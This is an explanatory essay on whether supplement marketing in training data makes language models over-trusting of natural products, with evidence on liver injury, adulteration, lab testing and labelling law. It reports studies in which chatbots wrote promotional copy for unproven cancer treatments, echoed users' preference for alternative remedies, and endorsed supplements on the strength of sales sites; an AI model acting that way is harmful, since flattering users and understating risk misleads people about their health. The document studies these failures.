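# How supplement marketing in training data may make language models too trusting of natural substances

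## The claim and the steps it depends on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by predicting text, much of which comes from web pages. Many of the pages about herbs, vitamins and minerals exist to sell the products they describe. Models that learn from these pages may therefore rate natural substances as safer or more useful than the evidence allows. "Natural substances" here means plants, plant extracts, vitamins, minerals and similar products that people take for their health. About one third of US adults were using AI tools for health information or advice in March 2026, according to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

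If someone asks a chatbot, "Is it safe to take a turmeric capsule every day?", an over-trusting answer might say that turmeric is a spice with thousands of years of use, that its main active compound, curcumin, supports joint health, and that most people tolerate it well, though a few get an upset stomach. Nearly all of that is defensible, but it leaves out the risk of liver injury. Akhtar, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Rarely reported cases of hepatotoxicity associated with turmeric- and curcuminoid-containing dietary supplements*, reviewed the safety record for the United States Pharmacopeia, a nonprofit that sets quality standards for medicines and supplements. They recommended a label caution that liver problems occur very rarely, that people with a history of them should ask a clinician first, and that anyone who develops abdominal pain, dark urine or jaundice should stop taking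 the supplement. The injury typically appears after one to four months of use and usually clears up once the person stops, though a few patients have gone on to acute liver failure. Comparing capsules with the spice is also misleading, because an average Indian diet supplies 60 to 100 mg of curcumin a day, while supplements typically contain concentrated extracts, at doses of up to 3,000 mg.

A better answer would still tell most people that their risk is small. It would also tell them which symptoms to watch for.

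The over-trusting answer is an example of what a benign lean would produce. A benign lean is a tendency to call a natural substance safe or helpful more readily than the evidence warrants, or more readily than the model would for an equally risky synthetic drug. These two comparisons can give different results. A model that is too positive about every pill departs from the evidence without favouring natural substances. A model that overstates the dangers of synthetic drugs can seem to favour herbs even if it describes them accurately. One bad answer is weak evidence of a lean by either comparison, because a lean consists of errors that run mostly in one direction over many questions.

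### How web pages turn into expectations

Training begins with a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text. A program feeds the model the start of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, this lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If "a daily turmeric capsule is" continued with "safe" nine times in ten and with "risky" once, the best prediction would be 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "risky", regardless of how turmeric affects the liver.

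Frequencies depend on context, however. A model that predicts well also learns that different text follows an "Add to cart" button than follows a toxicology abstract. So even with a corpus full of sales copy, how the model completes a plain question depends on which training contexts the question most resembles.

Developers filter text before training models on it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They cut these to 38.8 billion using blocklists for spam and adult sites and rules on length, repetition and language, then to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates. Next, a classifier scored each page by its resemblance to chatbot conversations and to plain-language explanations for lay readers.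 The team discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times.

They sorted pages by topic, not format, so a hospital's page on turmeric and a shop's page on turmeric can end up in the same group. None of these operations checks whether a claim is true. A fluent article that explains what turmeric is good for and ends in an affiliate link might well score highly, although this is an inference from the filter's design, not a measurement.

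Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3, this meant supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference tuning, which makes the better of two answers more likely, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the family's post-training and 5.93 trillion for the main pretraining stage, a ratio of about 1 to 130. Post-training still clearly changes how a model behaves, so the ratio alone cannot show which stage has more influence when they conflict.

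Retrieval leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged. When a question arrives, the system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Good documents can correct a bad expectation, but DeVerna and colleagues caution that access to many sources does not guarantee that the reliable ones get priority.

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing the data. Here it means the answer a language model tends to give before it sees case-specific evidence, such as the dose, the user's liver history or a retrieved safety notice. A mistaken prior does damage mainly when that evidence is missing. For example, a user who has never heard that turmeric can injure the liver has no reason to mention a liver condition.

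### Five steps from marketing to misplaced trust

For supplement marketing to cause a benign lean, five things have to hold:

1. Commercial health text (shop pages, affiliate articles, testimonials and other writing meant to sell a health product or service) is still abundant in the pretraining corpus after filtering.
2. This text stresses benefit and omits harm.
3. The model carries the pattern over into ordinary answers, instead of confining it to sales language.
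4. Post-training does not undo it.
5. The assistant's answers then understate risk.

No single study appears to have followed all five steps for natural substances. The available evidence concerns individual steps, and some of it comes from other subjects. The whole claim is also less likely to be true than any one step. If each step independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three.

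Supplement sellers have a commercial motive to produce this text. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, cites a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimate of 80,000 to 100,000 different supplements on the American market, and a market-research figure of $64 billion for sales in 2024. Sellers don't need FDA approval before they start, and the law lets them make vague claims of benefit. They are therefore likely to produce a lot of one-sided marketing, but only a count in a real training corpus can show how much of it remains after filtering.

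The step most open to doubt is that what a model learns from sales copy carries over to its ordinary answers. A model could learn to write excellent advertisements and still answer a worried customer soberly, and tests do not always measure the two separately. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) ran 1,272 conversations about cancer treatments with 14 models. Half of the treatments were standard and half alternative. Of the 111 conversations with a critical safety failure, 105 involved promotional copy that the script had asked for. Writing such copy is a real hazard, but it is little evidence of what the same models would tell someone who only wants to know if a remedy works. Experiments on whether models learn to discount unreliable sources are more directly relevant to this step.

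The best evidence on whether early habits survive post-training concerns social stereotypes. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one loaded word, such as calling the people of a country "lazy" or "diligent". They checked which sentence a model assigned a higher probability at more than 780 saved points in the training of several model families. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model, the preference for the stereotype rose most sharply within the first 7 per cent of pretraining and then stayed roughly level, including through post-training. The preference also tended to be stronger when the stereotyped pairing of words was the more frequent one in the corpus. The marketing hypothesis depends on the same relationship holding for "turmeric" and "safe".

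*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar result for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Models kept the biases they had from pretraining even when the researchers fine-tuned them on different instruction data. These parallels make it plausible that a tendency to treat natural substances as benign would survive fine-tuning, but they do not establish it, because training an assistant to be careful about medicine directly targets the answers in question.

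### Other explanations for the same answers

A reassuring answer about turmeric is what the marketing account predicts, and at least four other accounts predict it too.

Most natural products are low-risk at usual doses, so reassurance may be correct. Akhtar and colleagues, for example, found no serious adverse events in the reviews of turmeric trials they examined. But one of those reviews rated 33 of its 72 trials at high risk of bias, and trials are poor at detecting rare harms. When *n* people take a product and none falls ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. One meta-analysis of curcumin and liver function pooled 1,948 participants. Even if all of them had taken curcumin and none had suffered a liver injury, a rate of about one in 650 would remain possible. An honest answer has to convey both the low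 risk and the limits of the evidence.

Assistants are also trained to please, and may tell users what they hope to hear. In the cancer conversations, Kouzy and colleagues rated 15.4 per cent of those on alternative treatments unsafe when the user favoured the treatment, and 1.6 per cent when the user doubted it. Standard treatments showed the reverse pattern, with 13.4 per cent unsafe when the user doubted the treatment and 8.7 per cent when the user favoured it, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. A fixed bias toward natural remedies would appear whatever the user's tone, but these answers largely followed the tone. Part of the difference probably comes from the script, since asking an assistant to advertise an unproven therapy is more likely to produce an unsafe answer than asking it to criticise one.

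Testing base models is one way to separate the two accounts. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow cues such as a user's suggested answer, and that post-training amplifies the internal pattern behind cue-following three- to fivefold. If a base model is already too trusting of natural substances, that would therefore be hard to attribute to eagerness to please.

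The research literature itself may lean positive, in which case a model could learn that lean from journals alone. The tone varies widely in papers on ashwagandha, a herb that many people take for stress. McIntyre, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Ashwagandha (Withania somnifera)-Associated Liver Injury*, collected 25 published cases and concluded that they form a reproducible clinical syndrome. One patient needed a liver transplant, and three who already had cirrhosis died. *Comprehensive safety evaluation of Withania somnifera (Ashwagandha)* also discusses published reports of liver injury, but describes the herb as generally safe and the injuries as rare and dependent on context. The two descriptions are compatible, but a model that had learned only from the second would describe ashwagandha much as a supplement label does.

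Finally, retrieved pages or advertisements may make an answer too trusting, whatever the model learned in training. Two Japanese studies form a rough natural experiment. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot, which searches the web, whether each of 30 popular supplements works against each of six conditions. Copilot called the supplement effective in 29 to 48 per cent of answers, depending on its mode. Nearly three quarters of its citations led to unverified sources such as blogs and sales sites. Two physicians who assessed the evidence found only three of the 180 pairings effective. In *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*, the same group (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT. GPT-4 called the supplement effective in 11 per cent of answers, and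 the later GPT-4o did so in 10 per cent.

Copilot also ran on GPT-4, and both sets of GPT-4 answers date from the summer of 2023. This suggests that the gap between them comes from the pages Copilot fetched, although Microsoft's own adjustments to Copilot could explain some of it. ChatGPT's 20 endorsements out of 180 still exceed the physicians' three, so the model itself may also be slightly too inclined to endorse. All of these systems are now old, and the questions concerned benefit, not safety.

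### Why most of the direct evidence comes from open models

Tracing a model's excessive trust in natural substances back to marketing requires its training text, which the leading laboratories do not publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. Developers that let anyone download their models can still disclose little about them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release models this way, and they averaged 30.

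A few projects release the data as well. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, included OLMo and Apertus because their training data are public and their developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. With these models, a researcher can count the turmeric pages in the training data, question the base model, and repeat the questions after each later stage. But Olmo 3 is smaller than leading commercial models. It comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Ettinger and colleagues compare it mainly with open models of similar size. Anyone who applies a result from Olmo to a leading commercial assistant must assume that training produces the same tendencies in a larger model, even though its training text and post-training methods are undisclosed.

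## Building a reference standard for what natural products contain and do

Even with a fully open model, a researcher needs a reference standard to judge the model's answers about a substance such as turmeric. A reference standard is a set of evidence-based answers that the researcher fixes in advance. For natural products, each entry has to cover whether the substance works for the purpose people take it for, whether the substance itself is hazardous, and whether products sold under its name contain what their labels list.

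A single overall grade would mix these questions together. Suppose a man buys a herbal pill for erectile dysfunction. The herbs may be ineffective and harmless, but the pill may also contain sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra. Tucker, Fischer and colleagues point out in *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* (2018) that sildenafil can lower blood pressure to dangerous levels in men who take nitrates. These men should not take Viagra, so they may turn to an "all-natural" product instead. A model could correctly judge the herbs harmless and still miss this danger in the pill.

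People can also blame a plant for the effects of a hidden drug. According to *Acute liver injury linked to an adulterated weight-loss product*, drugs added on purpose and left off the label frequently cause the liver injuries attributed to herbal products. Góis, de Souza and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *Liver Injury Associated With Irregular Herbal Products*, which describes five suspected cases from a hospital in Brazil. The US Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network, a research programme that enrols patients with such injuries, reassessed 54 supplement cases using chemical analyses of the products. In 12 cases, the product contained a known liver toxin not listed on its label, most often an anabolic steroid. A standard that took every case report at face value would overstate the danger of some plants.

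### What laboratories find in products on sale

The dose in a melatonin supplement, which people take for sleep, can differ widely from the amount on the label. MedPage Today's *Melatonin gummies may not contain what they claim, lab analysis shows* describes a study that Cohen and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They searched a federal database of supplement labels for newly introduced melatonin gummies, identified 30 brands and were able to test 25. Only three contained within 10 per cent of the declared amount of melatonin. One contained no melatonin but did contain 31.3 mg of cannabidiol (CBD), a compound from cannabis. In the other 24, the amount of melatonin ranged from 74 to 347 per cent of the label figure.

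The Council for Responsible Nutrition, the supplement industry's leading US trade association, disputed the study in *JAMA Research Letter Raises False Alarm Over Levels of Melatonin in Gummies* (2023). It called the method flawed and complained that the study confused products for adults with products for children. That complaint is relevant to what doctors should tell parents, but not to how many labels were wrong. Manufacturers also have an innocent reason to exceed the labelled amount, because melatonin breaks down in storage and a surplus keeps the dose up until the expiry date. This could explain a gummy with 115 per cent of the labelled amount, but hardly one with 347 per cent. The more serious limit is that Cohen's team tested one sample per brand, so the results cannot show what a brand usually contains.

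Navarro and colleagues, working with the liver injury network, analysed supplements that patients had handed over. Healio (2017) reports that 90 of the first 203 had accurate labels, or 44 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 51). Mislabelling affected 48 per cent of the botanical ingredients and 54 per cent of the vitamins, and was worst in bodybuilding products, at 79 per cent. After the network had tested 272 products, the overall rate was 51 per cent. Rates were similar among 166 products that the network's experts held responsible for the injury. If wrong labels explained most of the injuries, we would expect a higher rate in that group. A product with an accurate label can still contain a plant that damages the liver.

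Tucker and colleagues counted only drugs that should not be in supplements. They found 776 entries in the FDA's database of tainted products for 2007 to 2016, of which 353 were for sexual enhancement, 317 for weight loss and 92 for muscle building. In 757 cases the label did not declare the drug. Sildenafil or a close chemical relative was in 81 per cent of the sexual enhancement products. Sibutramine, an appetite suppressant that left the US market in 2010 because of its cardiovascular risks, was in 85 per cent of the weight-loss products. The FDA caught 28 products more than once, and 19 of those contained new drugs the second or third time.

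European records look much the same. Amidžić, Banović Fuentes and colleagues counted 235 records of drugs in sildenafil's class in the EU's food alert system from 2011 to 2022 (*Notifications and Health Consequences of Unauthorized Pharmaceuticals in Food Supplements*, 2023).

None of these studies drew a random sample of what people buy. The melatonin study comes closest, because it tried to include every newly listed brand of one kind of product. Navarro's products came from people who were already ill. The FDA was looking for violations, and where its warnings from 2014 to 2016 named a source, it was either targeted online purchases or the inspection of international mail. Dividing 776 by the 80,000 or more supplements on the American market gives less than 1 per cent, but that doesn't show how common adulteration is, because the FDA tests only some products and finds only some of the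 drugs.

The standard should therefore tie each mislabelling rate to a type of product. A weight-loss pill from an unknown website deserves a warning about hidden drugs, but a vitamin D tablet doesn't deserve the same one merely because it is also a supplement.

### How chemical assay and DNA barcoding work and fail

Most of these results come from chemical assays, usually liquid chromatography. A chemist dissolves the sample and pumps it through a packed column. Different compounds take different times to pass through, and a detector measures how much of each comes out. The chemist compares the result with a pure reference sample. Todorova, Dzhakova and colleagues (2026), in *Quality and Authenticity Evaluation of Red Yeast Rice Food Supplements*, used this method on red yeast rice, a mould-fermented rice that people take to lower cholesterol. Its main active compound, monacolin K, emerged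 after about 5.2 minutes.

This kind of assay is good at measuring the amount of a known compound, but it can miss anything the chemist did not look for. It also cannot show where a molecule came from. One of the two forms of monacolin K is chemically identical to the prescription drug lovastatin, so a manufacturer could add cheap lovastatin to rice that contains little monacolin K and pass the test. Todorova and colleagues found no simvastatin or rosuvastatin, two other statins, but they stress that this does not prove the monacolin K is natural. Telling the two sources apart requires another technique, such as measuring the ratio of carbon isotopes.

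Chemical analysis is even worse at identifying a plant's species, because related species often share compounds. DNA barcoding addresses this problem. *Horizon scan of DNA-based methods for quality control and monitoring* explains that a laboratory reads a short, standard stretch of DNA from the sample and compares it with a database of known species. The method works if the stretch varies less within a species than between species, a difference known as the barcoding gap. The gap may be too small in plant groups that hybridise or have only recently diverged. A variant called metabarcoding reads all the DNA in a mixture at once.

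Barcoding fails most often on finished products. *Detecting and Profiling of Milk Thistle Metabolites in Food Supplements* notes that processing usually destroys, degrades or mixes the DNA, which limits conventional barcoding to raw material and unprocessed single-ingredient preparations. An extract can be rich in a plant's active compounds but contain none of its readable DNA. Barcoding also cannot measure dose or detect the drug sildenafil.

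Reported results vary widely by plant. *Veronica officinalis Product Authentication Using DNA Metabarcoding and HPLC-MS* lists substitution rates from earlier barcoding studies that range from 6 per cent for saw palmetto to 50 per cent for ginseng, with black cohosh at 25 per cent. *DNA Metabarcoding Authentication of Ayurvedic Herbal Products on the European Market* summarizes earlier work that detected the named species in 89 per cent of echinacea products, 68 per cent of St John's wort products and 15 per cent of products sold as *Veronica officinalis*, a speedwell. A plant that goes undetected might still be in the product, with only its DNA missing. The speedwell result is more persuasive because the researchers combined DNA testing with chemical analysis and found a different speedwell in many of the products.

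The best-known and most disputed barcoding result dates from 2013, when Newmaster and colleagues reported that 59 per cent of the North American herbal products they tested contained plant species not listed on the label. Critics replied that barcoding works poorly on many finished products, and that traces of foreign DNA may come from pollen or dust rather than a substituted ingredient. In 2021, a group of scientists asked the University of Guelph, where Newmaster worked, to investigate the data. The university's inquiry did not find misconduct. A reference standard does not need the 59 per cent figure, because later studies cover individual plants and some check the DNA results against chemical analysis.

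Researchers disagree on which method should come first. *Medicinal Plants Recommended by the World Health Organization* argues for barcoding as an initial screen, because it can reject the wrong species before anyone pays for chemical analysis. That order makes sense for a sack of dried leaves, but chemical analysis is the better first step for a capsule sold in a shop, where the questions are how much of the compound it contains and what else is in it.

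### Kratom and its concentrates

Products sold under the same name can also have very different risks. Kratom is a tree whose leaves contain mitragynine and, usually in trace amounts, a psychoactive compound called 7-hydroxymitragynine, or 7-OH. Manufacturers can make 7-OH from mitragynine and sell it in concentrated form. In June 2025, the FDA sent warning letters to seven companies over tablets, gummies, drink mixes and liquid shots containing 7-OH.

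On 1 July 2026, *DEA files intent to temporarily move 7-OH, 3 related substances* (Weakley, 2026) reported that the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) intended to place 7-OH and three related compounds in Schedule I, the strictest category of US drug law. In August, DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) placed the three related compounds in that category. The order on 7-OH followed on 4 December and is due to take effect on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date* (2026).

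The December order separates concentrates from leaf by arithmetic. It covers solid products with more than 1 mg of 7-OH per gram. It also covers products in which the mass of mitragynine divided by the mass of 7-OH is less than 100. A powder with 20 mg of mitragynine and 0.5 mg of 7-OH per gram would stay under the first limit, but its ratio is 40, so the order would cover it. (The same limits apply to mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, one of the three related compounds, and to the two together.)

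The standard therefore needs separate entries for kratom leaf and concentrated 7-OH, each with a date and a country. Neither entry should treat legal status as a hazard grade, because leaf kratom's exclusion from the order does not mean it is safe. The DEA cites 169 adverse-event reports from 2023 to October 2026, including 154 serious ones and 21 that involved deaths. EconoTimes notes that these reports do not establish 7-OH as the sole cause of every death, and nobody knows how many people took it.

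Melatonin is a milder example of why the country matters. *Validated UHPLC Methods for Melatonin Quantification Reveal Regulatory Violations* reports that a registered Belgian online pharmacy supplied an Italian product labelled 1 mg. That dose complies with Italian rules but exceeds Belgium's daily limit of 0.3 mg.

### Grading hazard and recording what nobody knows

For liver injury, the most convenient source is LiverTox, a reference work from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It grades substances from A (a well-established cause of liver injury) to E (an unlikely cause), based largely on the number and quality of published cases. *Herbal and dietary supplement induced liver injury*, by Woo, Davis and colleagues, lists the grades from around 2020, when green tea, kava and black cohosh had an A, kratom a B, and red yeast rice and valerian a C.

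These letters indicate how sure experts are that a substance can injure the liver, not how often it does. A popular product also has more chances to collect case reports than an obscure one. Michigan Medicine's *15 million Americans take supplements that may be toxic to the liver* reports that 4.7 per cent of surveyed US adults had taken at least one of six suspect botanicals, including green tea and turmeric, in the previous 30 days. Yet LiverTox describes the incidence of liver injury from supplements as probably very low, and adds that no reliable population figures exist. A model that tells a user green tea extract is very dangerous because it has an A is therefore also wrong, but in the opposite direction from a model that is too trusting of natural substances.

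For vitamins and minerals, NIH fact sheets give upper intake levels, the highest daily amounts likely to be safe for almost everyone. Authorities can differ widely on these levels. The US limit for vitamin B6 in adults is 100 mg a day, while the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set its limit at 12 mg in 2023. The standard should record both figures and accept an answer that follows either, as long as it does not treat the safety of doses between them as undisputed.

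Interaction databases cover a different kind of risk, which comes from taking two substances together. St John's wort, for example, makes the body clear many medicines faster and can make oral contraceptives less effective. A hazard grade for the herb alone would leave this out, so the entry has to name the other drug and the likely consequence, and the test question has to mention that the user takes that drug.

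Tucker and colleagues cite an estimate that links supplements to 23,000 US emergency visits and 2,000 hospital admissions a year. More than half of American adults take supplements, so that is very roughly one visit per 5,000 users a year. This average is reassuring, but it combines users of multivitamins with users of weight-loss stimulants, and it may miss illnesses that doctors and patients don't connect with a supplement.

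Calls to US poison centres about children who had swallowed melatonin rose by 530 per cent between 2012 and 2021. *Pediatric Melatonin Ingestions* attributes the rise mainly to accidental ingestion, and notes that US sales grew by about 150 per cent from 2016 to 2020. Having melatonin in more homes would increase calls even if it were no more toxic than before, so the number of calls alone can mislead readers about its toxicity. The advice to store it out of children's reach applies either way.

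Many cells in the standard will have to read "not known", and each of those needs a reason. The phrase "no known side effects" can mean that researchers looked in a large population and found no harm, which is evidence of safety, or that nobody has looked, which is not. When an entry reads "not known", the correct answer is to tell the user so. Answering "safe" counts as an error in the benign direction, and answering "dangerous" counts as an error in the opposite direction. Without this rule, a researcher would have to drop the uncertain substances, where a model may be most likely to fall back on the tone of its training text.

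### Thin trials and missing trials

The standard has the same weaknesses as the research behind it. Small trials can miss rare harms, as the turmeric trials did, and can give unstable estimates of benefit. The physicians in the Japanese studies rated very few uses of supplements as effective. But "not shown to work" may describe a remedy that failed in good trials or one that nobody has tested properly, and a fair standard distinguishes between the two.

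Publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than unfavourable ones, is harder to correct. Suppose researchers run 40 trials of a herb that does nothing. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about two will produce a statistically significant result by chance, one for the herb and one against it. If journals publish only the favourable trial, all the published evidence will wrongly suggest that the herb works. Trial registries, where researchers record a study before they begin, can reveal some of the missing results. Statistical checks that compare small trials with large ones need about ten trials to be much use, and many herbs have fewer.

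The bias may run the other way for harms. Journals are more likely to publish a case of liver failure than a report of someone who took a supplement for a year without problems, and companies keep many of the milder complaints in their own files. An entry based on a few small trials and some case reports should therefore express little confidence about either benefit or harm, and a model should not lose marks for expressing the same uncertainty.

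### A full entry: red yeast rice and lovastatin

Red yeast rice and lovastatin make a good twin pair, a natural product and a drug that share an active compound, because so much of the chemistry is known. The entry for red yeast rice might look like this:

| Question | Answer | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | It lowers LDL cholesterol; the European claim requires 10 mg of monacolin K a day | Whether a particular bottle supplies that much |
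| Is it hazardous? | It can cause the same muscle and liver harm as lovastatin, with severe cases from 3 mg a day | How often this happens, and what daily dose raises no concern |
| Does the product match its label? | Often not; the daily dose ranges from almost nothing to that of a prescription statin | Whether the monacolin K came from fermentation or from added lovastatin |

The first line is the least controversial. *Red yeast rice lowers cholesterol in physicians* reports a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial, and EFSA has twice accepted the claim that 10 mg of monacolin K a day helps to maintain normal LDL cholesterol. A model that dismissed red yeast rice as useless would be wrong. However, EFSA's reviews of health claims do not assess safety, so a seller can quote a favourable opinion that does not cover the risks.

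In a separate EFSA assessment of safety, *Scientific Opinion on additional scientific data related to the safety of monacolins*, Turck, Bohn and colleagues (2025) reviewed evidence that trade associations and their consultants had submitted in defence of the product. They concluded that as little as 3 mg a day could lead to severe liver injury or rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys, and they could not identify any daily intake free of safety concerns. They also mention a meta-analysis and a narrative review that an interested party had submitted earlier, and repeat EFSA's objection that the trials were too small to detect adverse effects.

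The dispute over how often monacolin K supplements cause serious harm is partly about how many people take them. The manufacturer of two supplements with 3 mg of monacolin K per tablet received 542 notifications from 2004 to 2019, including two of rhabdomyolysis and seven of serious hepatitis. One analysis estimated 2.3 million users from the number of tablets made, assuming that each user took one a day for a year. That gives about one case of rhabdomyolysis per million users. Turck and colleagues rejected the estimate because it ignores unsold tablets and differences in how people take them. They also note that consumers under-report harm from supplements, possibly because they assume the products are safe. The nine serious cases still show that harm at this dose is possible, even though one of the people with rhabdomyolysis was also taking a prescription statin and the other had previously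 reacted badly to one.

The evidence on content is unusually consistent. *Variability in strength of red yeast rice supplements purchased from mainstream retailers* (2017) tested 28 US brands. Two contained no detectable monacolin K. In the rest, the recommended daily serving supplied between 0.09 and 10.94 mg, a more than 120-fold range. The study's main limit is that the team analysed only one batch of each brand, according to Cohen, who also worked on this study and is quoted in Natural Products Insider's *Researchers find wide range of monacolin K in red yeast rice supplements*.

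Among 37 Italian products that Turck and colleagues discuss, 25 contained more monacolin K than their labels declared and nine contained less. The recommended dose exceeded 10 mg a day in 20 of them and reached 36 mg in one. Since 2022, the EU has required a daily portion to supply less than 3 mg of monacolins, but *Chemical Profiling and In Vitro Cytotoxicity Assessment of Commercial Red Yeast Rice* notes that official controls do not systematically test every product or batch. Todorova and colleagues bought 14 products from ordinary shops in Bulgaria and measured between 0.06 and 14.11 mg a day, with three products at 3 mg or more. The label of the strongest product did not state how much monacolin K it contained. They did not try to represent the whole market, and they measured only one form of monacolin K, so the true totals could be higher.

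If a question about the twins specifies 10 mg of monacolin K and 10 mg of lovastatin, a model should give nearly the same warnings for both. A milder answer for the red yeast rice would suggest that the name had changed the judgement. If the question is about products as people buy them, the answers should differ, because a licensed lovastatin tablet has a known dose and is usually prescribed by a doctor who can order blood tests. When someone asks whether red yeast rice is a gentler alternative to a statin, the model should say that it may contain a statin in an amount the label doesn't reliably show, that taking it on top of a prescribed statin raises the risk of muscle damage, and that unexplained muscle pain is a reason to stop and see a doctor.

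## How supplement marketing is worded and what it leaves out

Sellers of red yeast rice have little commercial reason to lead with warnings like these. What they write instead depends partly on the law, which in the United States is mainly the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994.

The FDA's *Label Claims for Conventional Foods and Dietary Supplements* describes three kinds of label claim. A nutrient content claim describes how much of a nutrient a product contains, such as "high in vitamin C". A health claim links a substance to a lower risk of a disease, and the FDA must review the evidence before a supplement maker can use one. A structure/function claim describes how an ingredient affects the normal structure or function of the body, as in "calcium builds strong bones", without naming a disease.

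The FDA does not approve structure/function claims in advance. The manufacturer must have evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading, send the FDA the wording within 30 days of first marketing the product with the claim, and print a disclaimer. The disclaimer, reproduced in the law firm BCLP's *FDA labeling guidance making structure function claims for dietary supplements*, states that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product "is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". None of these conditions requires the manufacturer to list side effects.

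A small change in wording can turn a structure/function claim into a disease claim. According to FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002), "supports the immune system" is acceptable, but "supports the body's antiviral capabilities" is a disease claim. A supplement can be marketed for "mild memory loss associated with aging" but not for Alzheimer's disease. These rules remove the most specific claims, which are also the easiest to test. A trial can show that fish oil does not prevent heart attacks, but it is hard to say what result would refute "supports heart health".

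In the European Union, EFSA assesses the evidence for each health claim, and the European Commission adds approved wording to a public register. Barrow, Hoey and Verhagen explain in *The Prevalence and Compliance of Health Claims on Food Supplements* (2026) that the big gap in this system is claims about plants. EFSA gave none of the first plant claims a positive opinion, largely because few had human studies behind them. Regulators suspended the assessment of plant claims in 2012 and put 2,078 of them on hold. Sellers may use these claims while they wait for a decision.

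Barrow and her co-authors also checked 2,604 claims on 192 supplements from two Dublin shops and their websites. The register listed 81 per cent of the claims in the shops and 76 per cent of those online as authorised. But for plant products, 59 per cent of claims in the shops and 68 per cent online broke the rules in some way. Vojvodić, Kobiljski and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Herbal Food Supplements*, found worse compliance in Serbia, which has similar rules and also registers supplements before sale. Of 75 herbal products with health claims, only eight fully complied with the register of authorised claims, and their claims were all about added vitamins and minerals. Another 29 used on-hold claims correctly.

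In the United Kingdom, the Advertising Standards Authority rules on individual advertisements, often after a complaint, and can tell an advertiser not to repeat a claim. It publishes its reasons, so a language model may learn from the rebuttal as well as from the advertisement.

### What label and web-page counts have found

Fish oil sellers rely heavily on structure/function claims. *Health Claims and Doses of Fish Oil Supplements in the US* (Assadourian, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,819 labels from an NIH database and found at least one health claim on 2,082 of them, or 74 per cent. Of those 2,082, 399 used FDA-reviewed wording, and the other 1,683 made only structure/function claims such as "promotes heart health". Yet several large trials have found no cardiovascular benefit at supplement doses.

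Nutritional Outlook (2023) quotes an omega-3 trade association official who accused the study of ignoring research favourable to fish oil. His objection is about whether fish oil works, so it does not dispute the count of labels claiming that it does. But the count gives an obscure brand as much weight as a bestseller, so it cannot show which claims shoppers see most.

A product's legal category can make a large difference to its warnings. Devil's claw is a southern African plant whose root people take for joint pain. European companies sell it either as a food supplement or as a herbal medicine, which has to meet stricter rules. Bargsten and Seifert (2025), in *Devil’s claw (Harpagophytum procumbens)*, compared products from six online shops:

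| Information given | 18 EU food supplements | 24 US supplements | 10 EU herbal medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible adverse reactions | 6% | 0% | 100% |
| At least one group who should not take it | 22% | 62% | 100% |
| Anything about drug interactions | 17% | 4% | 100% (all "none known") |

Part of this gap comes from the choice of documents. Bargsten and Seifert read the package leaflets for the medicines but the manufacturers' product information for the supplements. *Prescriptions of homeopathic remedies* shows how much this choice can matter. All the package leaflets mentioned adverse reactions, but only 25 per cent of the company websites did, and every website claimed that the remedy worked. If a model learned from the websites alone, its training data would contain far fewer warnings than if it also learned from the leaflets.

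Manufacturers include the warnings that the law requires far more often than voluntary ones. *Disinformation on dietary supplements by German influencers on Instagram* (Ricke and Seifert, 2024) examined 105 supplements in 78 posts. Manufacturers gave the warning not to exceed the recommended dose, which German law requires, for 90 per cent of the products. They mentioned adverse effects, which is voluntary, for 21 per cent. The influencers offered discount codes for 66 of the products, but they mentioned adverse effects for only two and never warned about overdose or drug interactions.

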